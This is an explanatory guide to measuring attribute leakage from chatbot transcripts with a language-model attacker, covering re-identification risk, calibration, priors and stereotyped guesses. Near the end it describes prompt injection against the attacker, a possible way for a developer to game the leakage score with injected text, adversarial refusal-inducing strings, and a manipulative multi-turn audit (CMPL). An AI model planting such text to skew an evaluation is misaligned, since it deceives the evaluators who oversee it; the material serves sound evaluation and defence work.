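Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, used this kind of joint risk to test text anonymisation tools. They generated texts, including chatbot conversations, from real census records. After each tool edited the texts, an attacker guessed the person's attributes. A correct name, phone number or other direct identifier counted as identification. Otherwise, the researchers used a statistical model of the US population to estimate the chance that the correctly guessed attributes would pick out the right person. They counted a chance above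 one in five as identification, which corresponds to fewer than five people sharing those attributes.

The risk rose with the number of attributes in the text. With nine attributes and no direct identifiers, the attacker could still identify 60% of people after Microsoft's Presidio tool had edited the texts. The researchers had selected records whose attributes nearly singled people out, so these people were unusually identifiable. The calculation also uses only the correct guesses, whereas a real adversary would not know which guesses to trust.

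BRANCH, a method from Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, estimates the size of the group without a database. A language model does roughly what the nurse example did by hand:

1. It picks out the personal facts in a text and puts them in an order for which statistics are likely to exist. The share of technology workers who are women, for example, is easier to find than the share of women who work in technology.
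2. For each fact, it decides which of the earlier facts make a difference to the probability.
3. It estimates a starting population and the share of people who match each fact, given the earlier facts that matter.
4. A program multiplies these numbers to give k, the expected number of people who match them all.

The second step prevents large errors. In the researchers' example, about 10% of people have social anxiety, but about 50% of autistic people do. Treating autism and social anxiety as unrelated would make the estimated number of people with both five times too small.

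With OpenAI's o3-mini model, BRANCH came within a factor of five of the human annotators' figure 73% of the time, compared with 59% when the same model reasoned step by step. On real ChatGPT conversations, the results were 73% and 48%. That is accurate enough to tell a group of ten from a group of ten thousand, but when the estimate is five people, the actual number could easily be one or 25. A k of 1 means that someone who already knew those facts about the user, such as a friend, could recognise them, not that any stranger could name them.

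In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) applied a simpler version to real chatbot messages. It treats some related facts as independent. They expect this to make groups look too small, which errs on the side of caution. That is true of people with both autism and social anxiety, but male nurses look too numerous. If half the adults in the imaginary town are men, ignoring the link between sex and occupation gives 500 male nurses instead of 100. Their version also assumes a population of 400 million when a message gives too little information, so a message that the model cannot assess may look safe.

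An evaluator could measure joint risk in a leakage evaluation by calculating the share of users whose correctly guessed attributes, taken together, match fewer than five people, and comparing that share between the tested and comparison conversations. This would detect an assistant that draws out a little information about every attribute, even though its excess leakage on each one might look harmless.

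### Attributes nobody listed

Protection can depend heavily on the list of attributes. Krčo and colleagues also tested an anonymiser that rewrites a text repeatedly, using an attacker's guesses to find what still needs removing. When given all fifteen types of identifier in the benchmark, the anonymiser reduced identification from 100% to 2% on texts that stated the facts plainly. When given a random five of the fifteen, it reduced identification only to 44%.

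The same could happen with an assistant. Kaneko and colleagues found that a short instruction reduced the leakage of an assistant with memory from 58% to 53%, the level without memory. The instruction named the 24 attributes and told the assistant not to state them, assume them or ask users to confirm them. Because the researchers measured leakage on the same 24 attributes, the result doesn't show how the instruction would affect leakage of others, such as religion or sexual orientation.

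One way to find missing attributes is to ask a model an open question. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt for listing every lasting trait a conversation suggests about the user, with a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. An evaluator could run a similar prompt on some trial conversations and add any recurring traits to the attribute list. The original prompt excludes the assistant's messages as evidence, so the evaluator would have to change that to catch facts the assistant stated.

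The answers are less useful as a score, because there is usually no true value to check them against. If a simulated user mentions going to church and the profile has no religion, the user model added that detail. To score religion, the evaluator would need to add it to the profiles and generate new conversations. It also makes sense to keep a few attributes secret from the developer, so that nobody can prepare the assistant for those questions.

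### Fixing the set and reporting each attribute

The evaluator should write down the attributes, their possible answers and any weights before seeing the attacker's guesses on the main conversations. Otherwise, someone who prefers assistant B in the example above could find a reason to drop location after seeing the results. The evaluator can use trial conversations to find bands that are too wide or attributes that never come up, but should leave those conversations out of the final score.

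The results should then give the excess leakage for each attribute, even if they also include an average. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), an evaluation of how AI agents handle private data, agents built on Claude models and GPT-6 generally protected passport numbers and passwords better than less obviously private information, such as personal preferences and booking details, so a single leakage rate would depend mostly on how many items of each kind the test contained.

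An overall figure can even make a simulation look more realistic than it is. Wang and colleagues' attacker found evidence for about nine attributes per conversation in both the simulated chats and the real counselling transcripts, but the totals matched because two errors in the simulation cancelled out. The attacker found evidence of how depressed the person was in 86% of the simulated chats and 27% of the real sessions, and evidence of the person's sex in 25% of the simulated chats and 86% of the real sessions.

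A report should also give the number of guesses behind each result. The same attacker was 100% accurate on the region where users lived, but it guessed in only one of the 240 chats.

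## Setting up the attacker model

The evaluator next writes the attacker's instructions, which specify what text the attacker reads, when it reads it and what kind of answer it gives. These choices can change the score even when the model and the conversations stay the same. Using a stronger or weaker model will also change the score.

### What the attacker reads

If the attacker reads only the user's messages, some of them will make no sense. For example, if the assistant asks "Are you married?" and the user replies "Yes", the attacker can't tell from the reply alone that the user is married.

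But the assistant's messages also contain its guesses about the user. Suppose a security guard asks how to sleep after night shifts, and the assistant offers tips "for nurses like you". The guard ignores the mistake, and the attacker answers "nurse". If the user is a nurse, the same answer is correct, even though the attacker may only be repeating the assistant. It is reasonable to count the guess as leakage because someone who obtained the chat would see it, but the user didn't reveal it.

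*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* extracts user attributes to build profiles for personalising later replies, where a wrong entry does harm. Its extraction prompt excludes the assistant's messages as evidence, but some wrong entries remain. Human annotators doubted or rejected 1,225 of the extracted attributes, and in 16.1% of those the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user. This category includes material the assistant had added. In one case, the model took "five years of marketing experience" from a fictional cover letter.

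Kaneko and colleagues gave their attacker the full stored record, which held a summary of each session instead of the transcripts. They told the model writing the summaries to leave out the assistant's assumptions, but it recorded some anyway. The assistant with memory brought up a wrong value from an earlier session in 3% of its replies. The new summary then recorded that value as true in 45% of cases, and the attacker gave it as an answer at the next reading in 33%. When the simulated users were not allowed to state their attributes, and so could hardly correct the assistant, the last two figures rose to 68% and 52%.

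The way a system stores a conversation can also change the score. Kaneko and colleagues stored conversations from assistants without memory both as summaries and with Mem0, a tool that keeps individual facts and updates or deletes them. The attacker got 51% right from the summaries and 48% from Mem0's facts with one model, and 58% and 53% with another. In the main experiment, giving the assistant access to its memory raised leakage by 5 to 8 points, so the storage format can matter almost as much as memory access.

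The text the attacker model should see depends on who might obtain it. A leaked chat log contains both sides, while someone who breaks into an assistant's memory may find only summaries. For chat logs, it makes sense to use both sides for the main score and repeat the attack on the user's messages alone. If the excess leakage mostly disappears, the attacker was relying on the assistant's words, either for its guesses about the user or for context that explains short replies. The user's messages still reflect the assistant's influence, because its questions prompted some of them.

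The instructions also need to specify whose attributes the attacker should guess. A user's question about their mother's insulin doesn't reveal whether the user has diabetes. Huang and colleagues told their attacker to distinguish the writer from relatives and other people.

### What the attacker returns

Kaneko and colleagues asked for the single most likely value of each attribute. This is easy to score, but it can miss what the attacker has learned. Suppose the user is a nurse, and the attacker gives "nurse" a probability of 10% after the comparison conversation and 40% after the tested one, but considers "teacher" slightly more likely both times. Its answer is wrong both times, so the measured excess leakage is zero.

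Ranked guesses recover some of this information. Huang and colleagues told their attacker to rank up to three guesses by likelihood and to leave places empty rather than guess arbitrarily. Among the assistants told not to overshare, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked slightly more than Gemini 3.8 Flash when only the first guess counted, but the two were nearly equal when any of the three could count (16.2% and 16.3%).

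The attacker's output is most informative when it assigns a probability to every possible value of the attribute. These probabilities show the rise from 10% to 40% in the nurse example, and how sure the attacker was when it was wrong. The difficulty is getting calibrated probabilities, so that values given a 40% probability are correct about 40% of the time.

### Where the probabilities come from

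A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the evaluator labels the possible answers A to E, the probabilities of those five letters, rescaled to add up to 100%, give a probability for each answer. The order of the answers can affect the result, and some providers don't show customers token probabilities. If the model reasons in writing before answering, the probabilities may mostly reflect the conclusion it has already written.

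Another method is to run the attacker many times with some randomness. If it answers "nurse" in 13 of 20 runs, its estimated probability for "nurse" is 65%. If the answers are free-form, someone has to group those that mean the same thing, such as "nurse" and "RN". This method works with any model, but 20 runs take 20 times as much compute as one, and a value that never comes up gets a probability of zero even if the attacker had some chance of giving it.

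Asking the attacker to state its confidence takes the least compute, and this can also be combined with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model begins a confidence figure with "0." and researchers read the probability of each possible next digit. A 7 counts as 0.75, the middle of the range from 0.7 to 0.8. If the model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.79.

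These methods can disagree about the same answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can have reliable token probabilities and unreliable stated confidence, or the reverse. Earlier studies disagreed about which method is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can depend on how researchers compare the methods. The evaluator should therefore use the same method for the tested and comparison conversations.

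### Checking stated confidence

An attacker is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the guesses it makes with 80% confidence are right. The confidence that models state is often poorly calibrated. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), broad evaluations have found that models are systematically overconfident and that question wording has a large effect. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models' answers consistent, says that reinforcement learning, a common training stage, can make calibration worse.

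Small models can be especially poor at reporting how confident they should be. In tests described in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. This matters to evaluators who use small local models to keep transcripts private.

To check calibration, the evaluator can run the attacker on separate conversations with known answers and group the guesses by confidence. A hypothetical check might look like this:

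| Stated confidence | Guesses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 120 | 78 (65%) |
| 70% to 89% | 50 | 26 (52%) |
| Below 70% | 30 | 9 (30%) |

The attacker is overconfident, but its stated confidence is still informative because its more confident guesses are right more often. The evaluator could treat a stated confidence of 95% as 65%. If accuracy were about the same in all three rows, the stated confidence would be useless.

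The check should use conversations similar to those in the main evaluation. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 17.6 points on familiar kinds of questions and 30.5 points on unfamiliar ones, before calibration training. These figures use a confidence estimate that combines stated confidence with repeated sampling. Checking the tested and comparison conversations separately is also worthwhile, because if longer conversations make the attacker more confident but no more accurate, an assistant with longer conversations will seem to leak more.

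*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) scores how far the attacker was from the true value in each of a set of separate cases, and finds the cutoff that covers about 95% of them. For a new person, it lists every value within that cutoff. The list should contain the true value about 95% of the time, provided the new cases resemble the earlier ones. The method therefore avoids relying on the attacker's confidence as a literal probability. A shorter list means the text has revealed more.

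An attacker can be well calibrated without learning anything from the transcripts. If 20% of users are nurses, an attacker that gives every user a 20% chance of being a nurse is perfectly calibrated.

### Abstentions and refusals

An attacker abstains when it answers that the value cannot be determined. Kaneko and colleagues counted this answer as wrong. An evaluator could instead leave abstentions out of the score, or replace each one with the prior's most likely value.

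Suppose there are 100 users in each set of conversations, and guessing the most common occupation is right for 20% of them. From the tested conversations, the attacker answers for 70 users, gets 42 right and abstains on 30. From the comparison conversations, it answers for 80, gets 44 right and abstains on 20. If the prior is also right for 20% of the users it abstained on, the results are:

| Treatment of abstentions | Tested | Comparison | Excess leakage |
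|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 42% | 44% | −2 points |
| Leave out | 60% | 55% | +5 points |
| Replace with the prior's guess | 48% | 48% | 0 points |

Depending on how the attacker's abstentions are scored, the same answers can make the assistant appear better than, worse than or equal to the comparison. Replacing each abstention with the most common value is usually fairest, because an attacker that learned nothing from the transcript could still guess that value. Counting abstentions as wrong can push the attacker's score below what it would get without a transcript. Leaving them out rewards an attacker that answers only the easy cases.

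The treatment of abstentions also affects real results. Kaneko and colleagues tested a strict filter that made simulated users rewrite any message from which a reader could narrow down an attribute. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the assistant and attacker, the filter reduced leakage by 9 points, from 56% to 47%. But accuracy on the questions the attacker answered fell by only 5 points, from 59% to 54%, while abstentions rose from 5% to 13%.

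When the attacker refuses to guess, the transcript may still contain many cues that another model might use. The evaluator should count refusals separately and retry them with different wording or another model before falling back on the prior.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, showed how much refusals can affect accuracy. Their defence rewrites revealing words in a user's text and then adds a string of tokens chosen to make an attacker begin its answer with a refusal. For models that kept answering, another string pushes them towards a wrong value. The defence reduced open models' accuracy from about 50% to below 5%. The added string removes nothing from the text, so a person could still pick up any cues that the rewriting left behind.

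### Reading once or after every turn

Having the attacker read a conversation once, at the end, takes little compute and matches what someone with a leaked log would do. Having it read after every turn can show which reply led the user to reveal something. The evaluator can do this with a finished conversation by giving the attacker the first exchange, then the first two, and so on.

Repeated readings also give the attacker more chances to be right by luck. An attacker that picked at random from five marital statuses in each of ten readings would be right at least once 89% of the time. Correct answers can also disappear in later readings. In Kaneko and colleagues' pilot with eight people, the attacker read the record after each of 30 sessions and guessed eight attributes per person. It got 38 of the 64 attributes right at some point, but only 34 after the last session.

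The evaluator should decide in advance whether the attacker's final answer must be right or whether one right answer at any point is enough, and should use the same number of readings for the comparison conversations. Kaneko and colleagues kept the readings independent by not showing the attacker its earlier answers. Otherwise, an attacker might stick with an early guess even when later messages contradicted it.

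### The CMPL audit

*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) presents an audit called CMPL (Conversational Manipulation for Privacy Leakage), in which the attacker makes a new prediction after every turn. In one test, an AI agent acts for a hospital and answers an insurer's questions about a patient's claim. The agent has the patient's records but must not reveal the patient's mental health condition. The attacker plays the insurer and has up to 100 turns to find out the condition.

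The audited agent therefore already holds the secret, whereas in a chat between a person and an assistant the user holds it. The adversary in CMPL also steers the conversation by choosing the questions. The method for deciding when a leak has occurred could still work for chat transcripts:

1. After each turn, the adversary's prediction model reads the conversation and chooses a condition from a list.
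2. The program divides the conversation into 20 fragments and asks for the prediction again 20 times, leaving out a different fragment each time.
3. The confidence score is the share of these 20 predictions that match the original one. A score of 0.9 means that 18 of them match.
4. The audit counts an inferred leak if the score reaches a threshold and the prediction is correct.

The researchers tested two adversaries on 20 synthetic patients. The one that planned several steps ahead inferred the condition of 70% of the patients at a threshold of 0.9. The one that chose its tactics one turn at a time did so for 60%. In one conversation, the agent mentioned that the patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the adversary correctly inferred depression.

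Das and colleagues' results give reason to doubt their description of the score as a calibrated measure of confidence. Leaving out a twentieth of a conversation usually changes little, so a wrong prediction can still be stable. The adversary gave a false diagnosis to every patient who had no mental health condition. It often mistook the agent's general remarks about depression or anxiety for hints about the patient. For one patient with adjustment disorder, the adversary's prediction was correct with a score of 0.9, but it changed to depression with a score of 1.0 after a general discussion of depression.

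The audit doesn't count these errors as false alarms, because it checks each prediction against the true value before recording a leak, which a real insurer couldn't do. An evaluation of chat transcripts that borrows this method should also report how many wrong predictions pass the threshold, including those that assign a condition to a healthy user.

The researchers also subtracted the probability the adversary gave the true condition before the conversation from the probability it gave at each turn. In the conversations with a leak, the average change was positive at most turns, and the largest was about 0.9. In those without a correct prediction, the average was mostly negative, but the change still reached about 0.9 at some turns. An evaluator who looked only at the end of those conversations could miss a turn when the adversary gave the true condition a high probability.

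### Checking the attacker

A low score may mean that the transcripts reveal little, or that the attacker isn't working. To find out, the evaluator can add a sentence such as "I'm a nurse" to some trial transcripts. The attacker should then name the occupation almost every time. If it doesn't, the program may be misreading the answers or cutting off long transcripts. To detect cut-offs, the sentence should appear near the beginning of some transcripts and near the end of others. Adding a false attribute value to one of the assistant's messages tests whether an attacker told to ignore those messages does.

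The opposite check is to give the attacker another user's transcript and score its guesses against the original user's true values. When transcripts are swapped at random, accuracy should fall to about what the attacker could achieve without a transcript, or somewhat lower if it confidently describes the wrong person. A much higher score suggests that the true values are reaching the attacker some other way, perhaps through a file name or an example in the prompt.

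The attacker must also stay the same throughout the evaluation. A provider may update a model without changing the name customers use to request it. If this happens after the attacker has processed the tested conversations but before it processes the comparison ones, the effect of the update could be mistaken for excess leakage. The evaluator should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, record the settings, and mix the two sets of conversations instead of running one after the other.

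Finally, a transcript can contain text that looks like instructions to the attacker. A user might paste in an email that ends "reply only with yes or no", and the attacker might follow it. Huang and colleagues told their attacker to treat the message "as data, not as instructions", and clear markers around the transcript can also help. The evaluator can test for this problem by giving the attacker a trial transcript with an added instruction to answer "undetermined" every time. If the attacker's answers change, a developer could lower an assistant's measured leakage by having it add a similar instruction to its replies. An attacker that passes this test could still be affected by the strings that Yan and colleagues used, which need not look like instructions, so a sudden rise in refusals or abstentions is a reason to read the transcripts.

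## What the attacker would guess without the conversation

In the worked example at the start, the attacker guessed 20% of occupations correctly without reading anything. That figure is the prior, and it depends on what the attacker is told beforehand. If told only that the users are adults, it might guess "shop assistant" for everyone. If also told that the chats come from a hospital's staff website, it would guess "nurse" and be right far more often.

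### Four kinds of prior

| Prior | What the guess relies on |
|---|---|
| Most common value | How often each value occurs among the users in the evaluation |
| Population statistics | Public data, plus any facts about the user that the adversary already has |
| The attacker's answer with no text | The model's own assumptions |
| The attacker's answer with everything except the conversation | Those assumptions, plus the task description, the name of the service and so on |

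Without the conversation, the attacker's easiest guess to calculate is the most common value. If two thirds of users are men, guessing "man" every time is right for 67% of users. No other method that treats all users alike does better. For example, guessing "man" for a random two thirds of users and "woman" for the rest is right about 56% of the time.

This prior assumes that the adversary knows the proportions among these users, but public statistics may describe a different group. In a group of ChatGPT users that Zaman and Garimella studied, 66% were men. National figures, in which the sexes are about equal, would have given an adversary little reason to guess "man" over "woman", and "woman" would have been right for only 34%. Statistics are more useful when the adversary knows other facts about the user. For example, age and occupation together predict income fairly well. Filling in a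 missing value from known ones is called imputation.

The evaluator can get the attacker's answer with no text by sending it the usual prompt with an empty transcript. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) did something close to this by giving 18 models 212 questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, chosen to contain no demographic information. They asked the models to guess the writer's gender, race, social status and education, and whether the writer lived in a city, with two options for each. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 chose an option almost every time. Most models that guessed favoured the options male, white, urban, well-off and highly educated.

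GPT-5 almost always abstained, which can inflate the measured gain. If an attacker abstains on every empty transcript and abstentions count as wrong, the prior in the worked example falls from 20% to zero and the gain rises from 26 points to 46. The evaluator can avoid this by requiring a guess or by replacing abstentions with the most common value.

A model forced to guess without the conversation can still guess badly. If it always guesses "American", it will score zero on a group with no Americans, and the conversations will then seem to reveal a great deal. It is therefore usually better to subtract the score from always guessing the most common value. The attacker's own guess is still worth recording because it shows which values the model tends to choose.

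Instructions can change how much the attacker relies on its assumptions. Khan and colleagues told their attacker not to guess from stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if the text did not support an inference. Zaman and Garimella told theirs to use its internal knowledge as well as the conversations. The second instruction is more realistic, because a real adversary has no reason to ignore what it already knows, but using it makes a good prior more important.

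### Adding the conversation to what the adversary already knows

*Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) scored the same attacker with and without the messages. The messages pass between AI agents in simulated office work, not between a person and an assistant. The sending agent knows a private fact about a case, such as an employee's dependence on a visa, and the attacker tries to infer it. Each of the three fields, procurement, healthcare referrals and human resources, has four possible facts.

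The attacker first guesses from the public side of the case, which includes the field, what the receiving agent asked for and the final output. It then guesses again with the messages added. The researchers call the difference ExcessGain:

ExcessGain = accuracy with public information and messages − accuracy with public information alone

Despite its name, ExcessGain is a gain over the prior. It is not excess leakage, which compares two sets of conversations. The results for three kinds of message were:

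| Messages | Without messages | With messages | ExcessGain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fact removed, related facts left in | 26.1% | 100% | 73.8 points |
| Message chosen in each case to reveal as little as possible | 26.1% | 48.7% | 22.5 points |
| General reason only | 26.1% | 21.6% | −4.6 points |

An attacker that knows the field and guesses among its four facts would be right about as often as the 26% measured here. An attacker that did not know the field would have to choose among twelve facts and, if they were equally common, would be right about 8% of the time. Subtracting 8% instead of 26% would attribute to the messages 18 points that came from knowing the field.

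The second row comes from a diagnostic program that was given the private fact and selected the least revealing message it could. The attacker still gained information because the choice of message depended on that fact. An assistant that becomes vague only when a sensitive subject comes up could leak information in a similar way.

The negative value in the last row means that the messages misled this attacker. An ideal attacker could have ignored them and stayed at 26%. Xu and colleagues kept negative values in their analysis but did not treat them as an improvement in privacy. Rounding them up to zero would have raised the average.

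ExcessGain also depends on the attacker. The figures in the table come from a classifier trained on 2,400 cases that used the same set of facts. Four general language models gained only 11 to 26 points from the messages in the first row.

An evaluator of chat transcripts can copy this design by first giving the attacker whatever a real adversary would already have. If the study asked a user to draft a nursing rota, the task description alone suggests the user's occupation. Xu and colleagues also define a stricter version in which the attacker starts with everything the sender had permission to share. In a chat, that would be the facts the user had to state to get help, so the gain would include only what the conversation revealed beyond them. Someone would have to decide which facts were necessary.

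The baseline that Huang and colleagues subtracted also came from full replies, written without any memory of the sensitive attribute, so it includes guesses based on other details about the user. For instance, some of the simulated users ate no beef or lamb, which might lead a guesser to name a religion even when the memory didn't mention one.

### What attacks on trained models showed

Privacy researchers encountered the problem of weak priors before anyone ran language models over chat logs. They were studying attacks on models trained on personal records, such as hospital admissions, in which an attacker who knows part of a patient's record uses the model to infer the rest. Several studies had reported that such attacks worked. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, asked whether the attackers had needed the model.

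They compared four attacks with imputation by a separate neural network, which predicted the missing value from the person's other attributes and had no access to the model under attack. They used US census records and Texas hospital records:

| Method | Census: gender | Census: race | Hospital: gender | Hospital: ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
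| Best attack using the model | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

The best attack beat always guessing the most common value by 2 to 12 points, but beat imputation by only 1 to 5. It also used imputation itself, multiplying the model's confidence in each value by the probability from imputation. In three of the four tests, the other attacks did no better than always guessing the most common value. Two of these attacks ignored how common each value was and got only 6% right on race.

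The quality of the prior made an even larger difference in another test. Each method picked the 100 patients it ranked most likely to be Hispanic from a group of 10,000 hospital patients, 28% of whom were Hispanic. The researchers varied how many other patients' records the attacker could learn from. They also introduced a stronger attack that examined the model's internal workings and combined the result with imputation.

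| Records available | Imputation | Stronger attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 64% | 2 points |
| 500 | 39% | 51% | 12 points |
| 50 | 24% | 50% | 26 points |

The attack became less accurate from row to row, but its advantage over imputation grew from 2 points to 26 because imputation's accuracy fell much further. Imputation was also less accurate when the records came from the wrong population. With 5,000 records from the hospitals with the fewest patients, where a smaller share of patients were Hispanic, its accuracy was 44% instead of 62%.

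The same point applies to transcripts because the evaluator wants to measure what the transcript adds, just as with the trained model. If the adversary already knows a user's age, job and town, the fair prior for income is the best guess from those facts. With a weaker prior, the evaluator would attribute to the conversation things the adversary could have worked out without it.

In *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024), Francis and Wagner found that prominent studies of anonymised data had used wrong baselines or none, and concluded that these studies overstated the risk. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) recommends using the most accurate baseline available. In its example, an attack looks harmful compared with a 50% baseline, but a better method reaches 98% without the person's data.

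Some attacks outperform even a good baseline. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) separates what an attacker learns about a population from what it learns about one person. The attack it describes recovered individuals' secret attributes more accurately than knowledge of the population alone would allow.

### A thousand ChatGPT histories

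Zaman and Garimella provide the closest real-world test of these ideas for chat logs. They used ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. Participants' true attributes came from a survey and, for gender, from the recruitment platform's records.

The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to flag messages in which users identified their own age, gender or background, and removed those messages. They then used the same model to guess each user's country, gender and age band from the remaining messages. Because both steps used the same model, the attacker was not a more capable model than the filter. But the filter judged messages one at a time, while the attacker could combine cues from a user's whole history.

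The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which combines recall and precision. For women, recall is the share of women the attacker identifies as women, and precision is the share of its "woman" guesses that are right. The weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for all values of an attribute, weighting each by its number of users.

| Attribute | Most common value | Trained classifier | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
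| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age band | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Only the first of these baselines, guessing the most common value, is a prior. The trained classifier used the vocabulary, style, topics and sentiment of the same messages Llama read, so it is a simpler attacker. The gap between it and Llama shows what a language model adds, which for age is only 3 points. We can see how much the messages gave away by comparing Llama with the most common value.

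The country comparison puts Llama at a disadvantage. The classifier learned from other donors and so could choose only among the four countries, while Llama could name any country. Llama named a country outside the four for 124 users, and 113 of those guesses were the United States or the United Kingdom. An attacker that knew the four possible countries would probably have scored higher. On the other hand, the filter left the language of the messages unchanged, and Portuguese is a strong cue for Brazil in this group.

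Much of the information was in the first 5% of each history. With that portion alone, the attacker's accuracy was 59% for country, 73% for gender and 43% for age, compared with 81%, 76% and 52% with the full histories.

An adversary might also hold other records. For 212 of the Indian donors, the researchers ran the same attack on Google and YouTube histories. Google searches alone gave a weighted F1 of 0.90 for gender, slightly above the 0.88 from ChatGPT chats, while the chats did better on age (0.54 against 0.44). If an adversary already had the searches, the fair prior would be the guess from those searches, and the chats might add little about gender.

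### The gender guesses, person by person

The group contained 697 men and 360 women. The attacker's recall was 0.89 for men and 0.50 for women, which gives these approximate counts:

| Attacker's answer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 623 | 181 |
| The other gender | 56 | 165 |
| No usable answer | 18 | 14 |

How far this beats always answering "man" depends on the measure:

| Measure | Always "man" | Attacker | Gain |
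|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted F1 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 24 points |
| Accuracy | 65.9% | 76.1% | 10 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 69.8% | 20 points |

Accuracy counts everyone equally, so always answering "man" does fairly well. Balanced accuracy averages the recall for men and the recall for women, which are 100% and zero for this constant answer. Weighted F1 penalises it twice. The F1 score is zero for women and only 0.79 for men, because a third of the "man" guesses are wrong. The same 1,057 guesses can therefore produce a headline gain of 24 points or 10, depending on the metric.

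The attacker's gain over always answering "man" came from identifying women. The constant answer is right about 697 people, and the attacker was right about 804. It correctly identified 181 women but missed 74 men. Always answering "man" would identify every man without reading any conversations, so the attacker's 89% recall for men does not by itself indicate severe exposure.

### Stereotypes that act through the text

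The attacker explained each guess in two or three sentences. Zaman and Garimella analysed 600 of these explanations and found four recurring assumptions:

| What the attacker saw | What it assumed | Effect on the guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, Linux, finance | A man | 165 of 360 women labelled as men |
| Advanced technical skill | Living in the US or UK | Recall of 0.75 for Nigeria and 0.53 for Pakistan |
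| Fluent English without local terms | Living in the US | Contributes to the same errors |
| Modern software, informal language | A young person | None of the 59 users aged 45 or over identified |

A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the errors fit these patterns. More text did little to correct the errors. The attacker identified 46% of the women after reading a quarter of their messages and 50% after reading all of them.

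The prompt may also have contributed, because its only example of a finished answer was for a father and ended with "Male". An evaluator can check for this by rerunning the attack with the example reversed.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, provide more direct evidence that topics can cause such errors. They built 14,000 conversations from templates to vary the topics while controlling what users said about themselves, and examined how three small open models represented the user. When users gave no demographic information, mentions of stereotypical foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits changed how the models represented them, especially their gender and race. For some groups, this happened even after users had stated who they were. In one conversation, a man discussed clothing design and the model represented him as a woman.

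Unlike an ordinary prior, a stereotype affects the attacker's guess only when something in the text triggers it. Testing the attacker on an empty transcript therefore won't show that it associates Linux with men. Subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the most common value doesn't fully remove the stereotype's effect either.

Suppose there are two men for every woman among the users, and men are 1.5 times as likely as women to ask about programming. Among people who ask, the odds are then 2 × 1.5 = 3 men to every woman, so an attacker using the correct ratio would be 75% sure that such a user is a man. An attacker that uses a ratio of ten instead of 1.5 would get odds of 20 to 1, or about 95%. Both would guess "man" and be correct for about three quarters of these users. They would also have guessed "man" without seeing the question, so their correct guesses are not evidence that the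 question leaked anything.

Suppose one of these programmers is a woman who also mentions something that women are five times as likely as men to mention. The accurate reader's odds fall from 3 men per woman to 0.6, so it answers "woman". The stereotyping attacker's odds fall from 20 men per woman to 4, so it still answers "man", and the evaluation records no leak even though her conversation contained a useful cue.

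Stereotypes therefore raise the score for users who fit them, because some of the attacker's correct guesses depend little on the conversation. They can lower it for users who don't, because the attacker may miss cues that a less biased attacker or a human reader would have used.

Stereotypes can even make excess leakage appear where there is none. Suppose two thirds of users are men and neither set of conversations contains any information about gender. The tested assistant steers people towards technical subjects, so the attacker answers "man" for 80% of users of either sex in the tested conversations, compared with 60% in the comparison conversations. The attacker will be correct for 60% of users in the tested set and 53% in the comparison set, an excess of almost 7 points. Balanced accuracy is worth calculating as well, because it would be 50% for both sets.

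### When the mix of users is wrong

An attacker that does better on men will also score higher when there are more men to guess. The table below keeps the two recalls from the ChatGPT histories and changes only the share of men:

| Share of men | Attacker's accuracy | Most common value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62.0% | 70.0% | −8.0 points |
| 50% | 69.8% | 50.0% | +19.8 points |
| 66% | 76.1% | 66.0% | +10.1 points |
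| 82% | 82.3% | 82.0% | +0.3 points |

The attacker's accuracy keeps rising as the share of men grows, but its gain over always guessing the most common sex is largest when men and women are equally represented and almost disappears when 82% are men.

The 212 Indian donors, of whom 174 were men, show a similar effect in real data. The attacker's weighted F1 for gender was higher for them (0.88) than for all 1,057 donors (0.76), but it improved less on the prior. Always answering "man" would score 0.74 for the Indian donors and 0.52 for the full group, so the attacker gained 14 points for the Indian donors and 24 for the full group.

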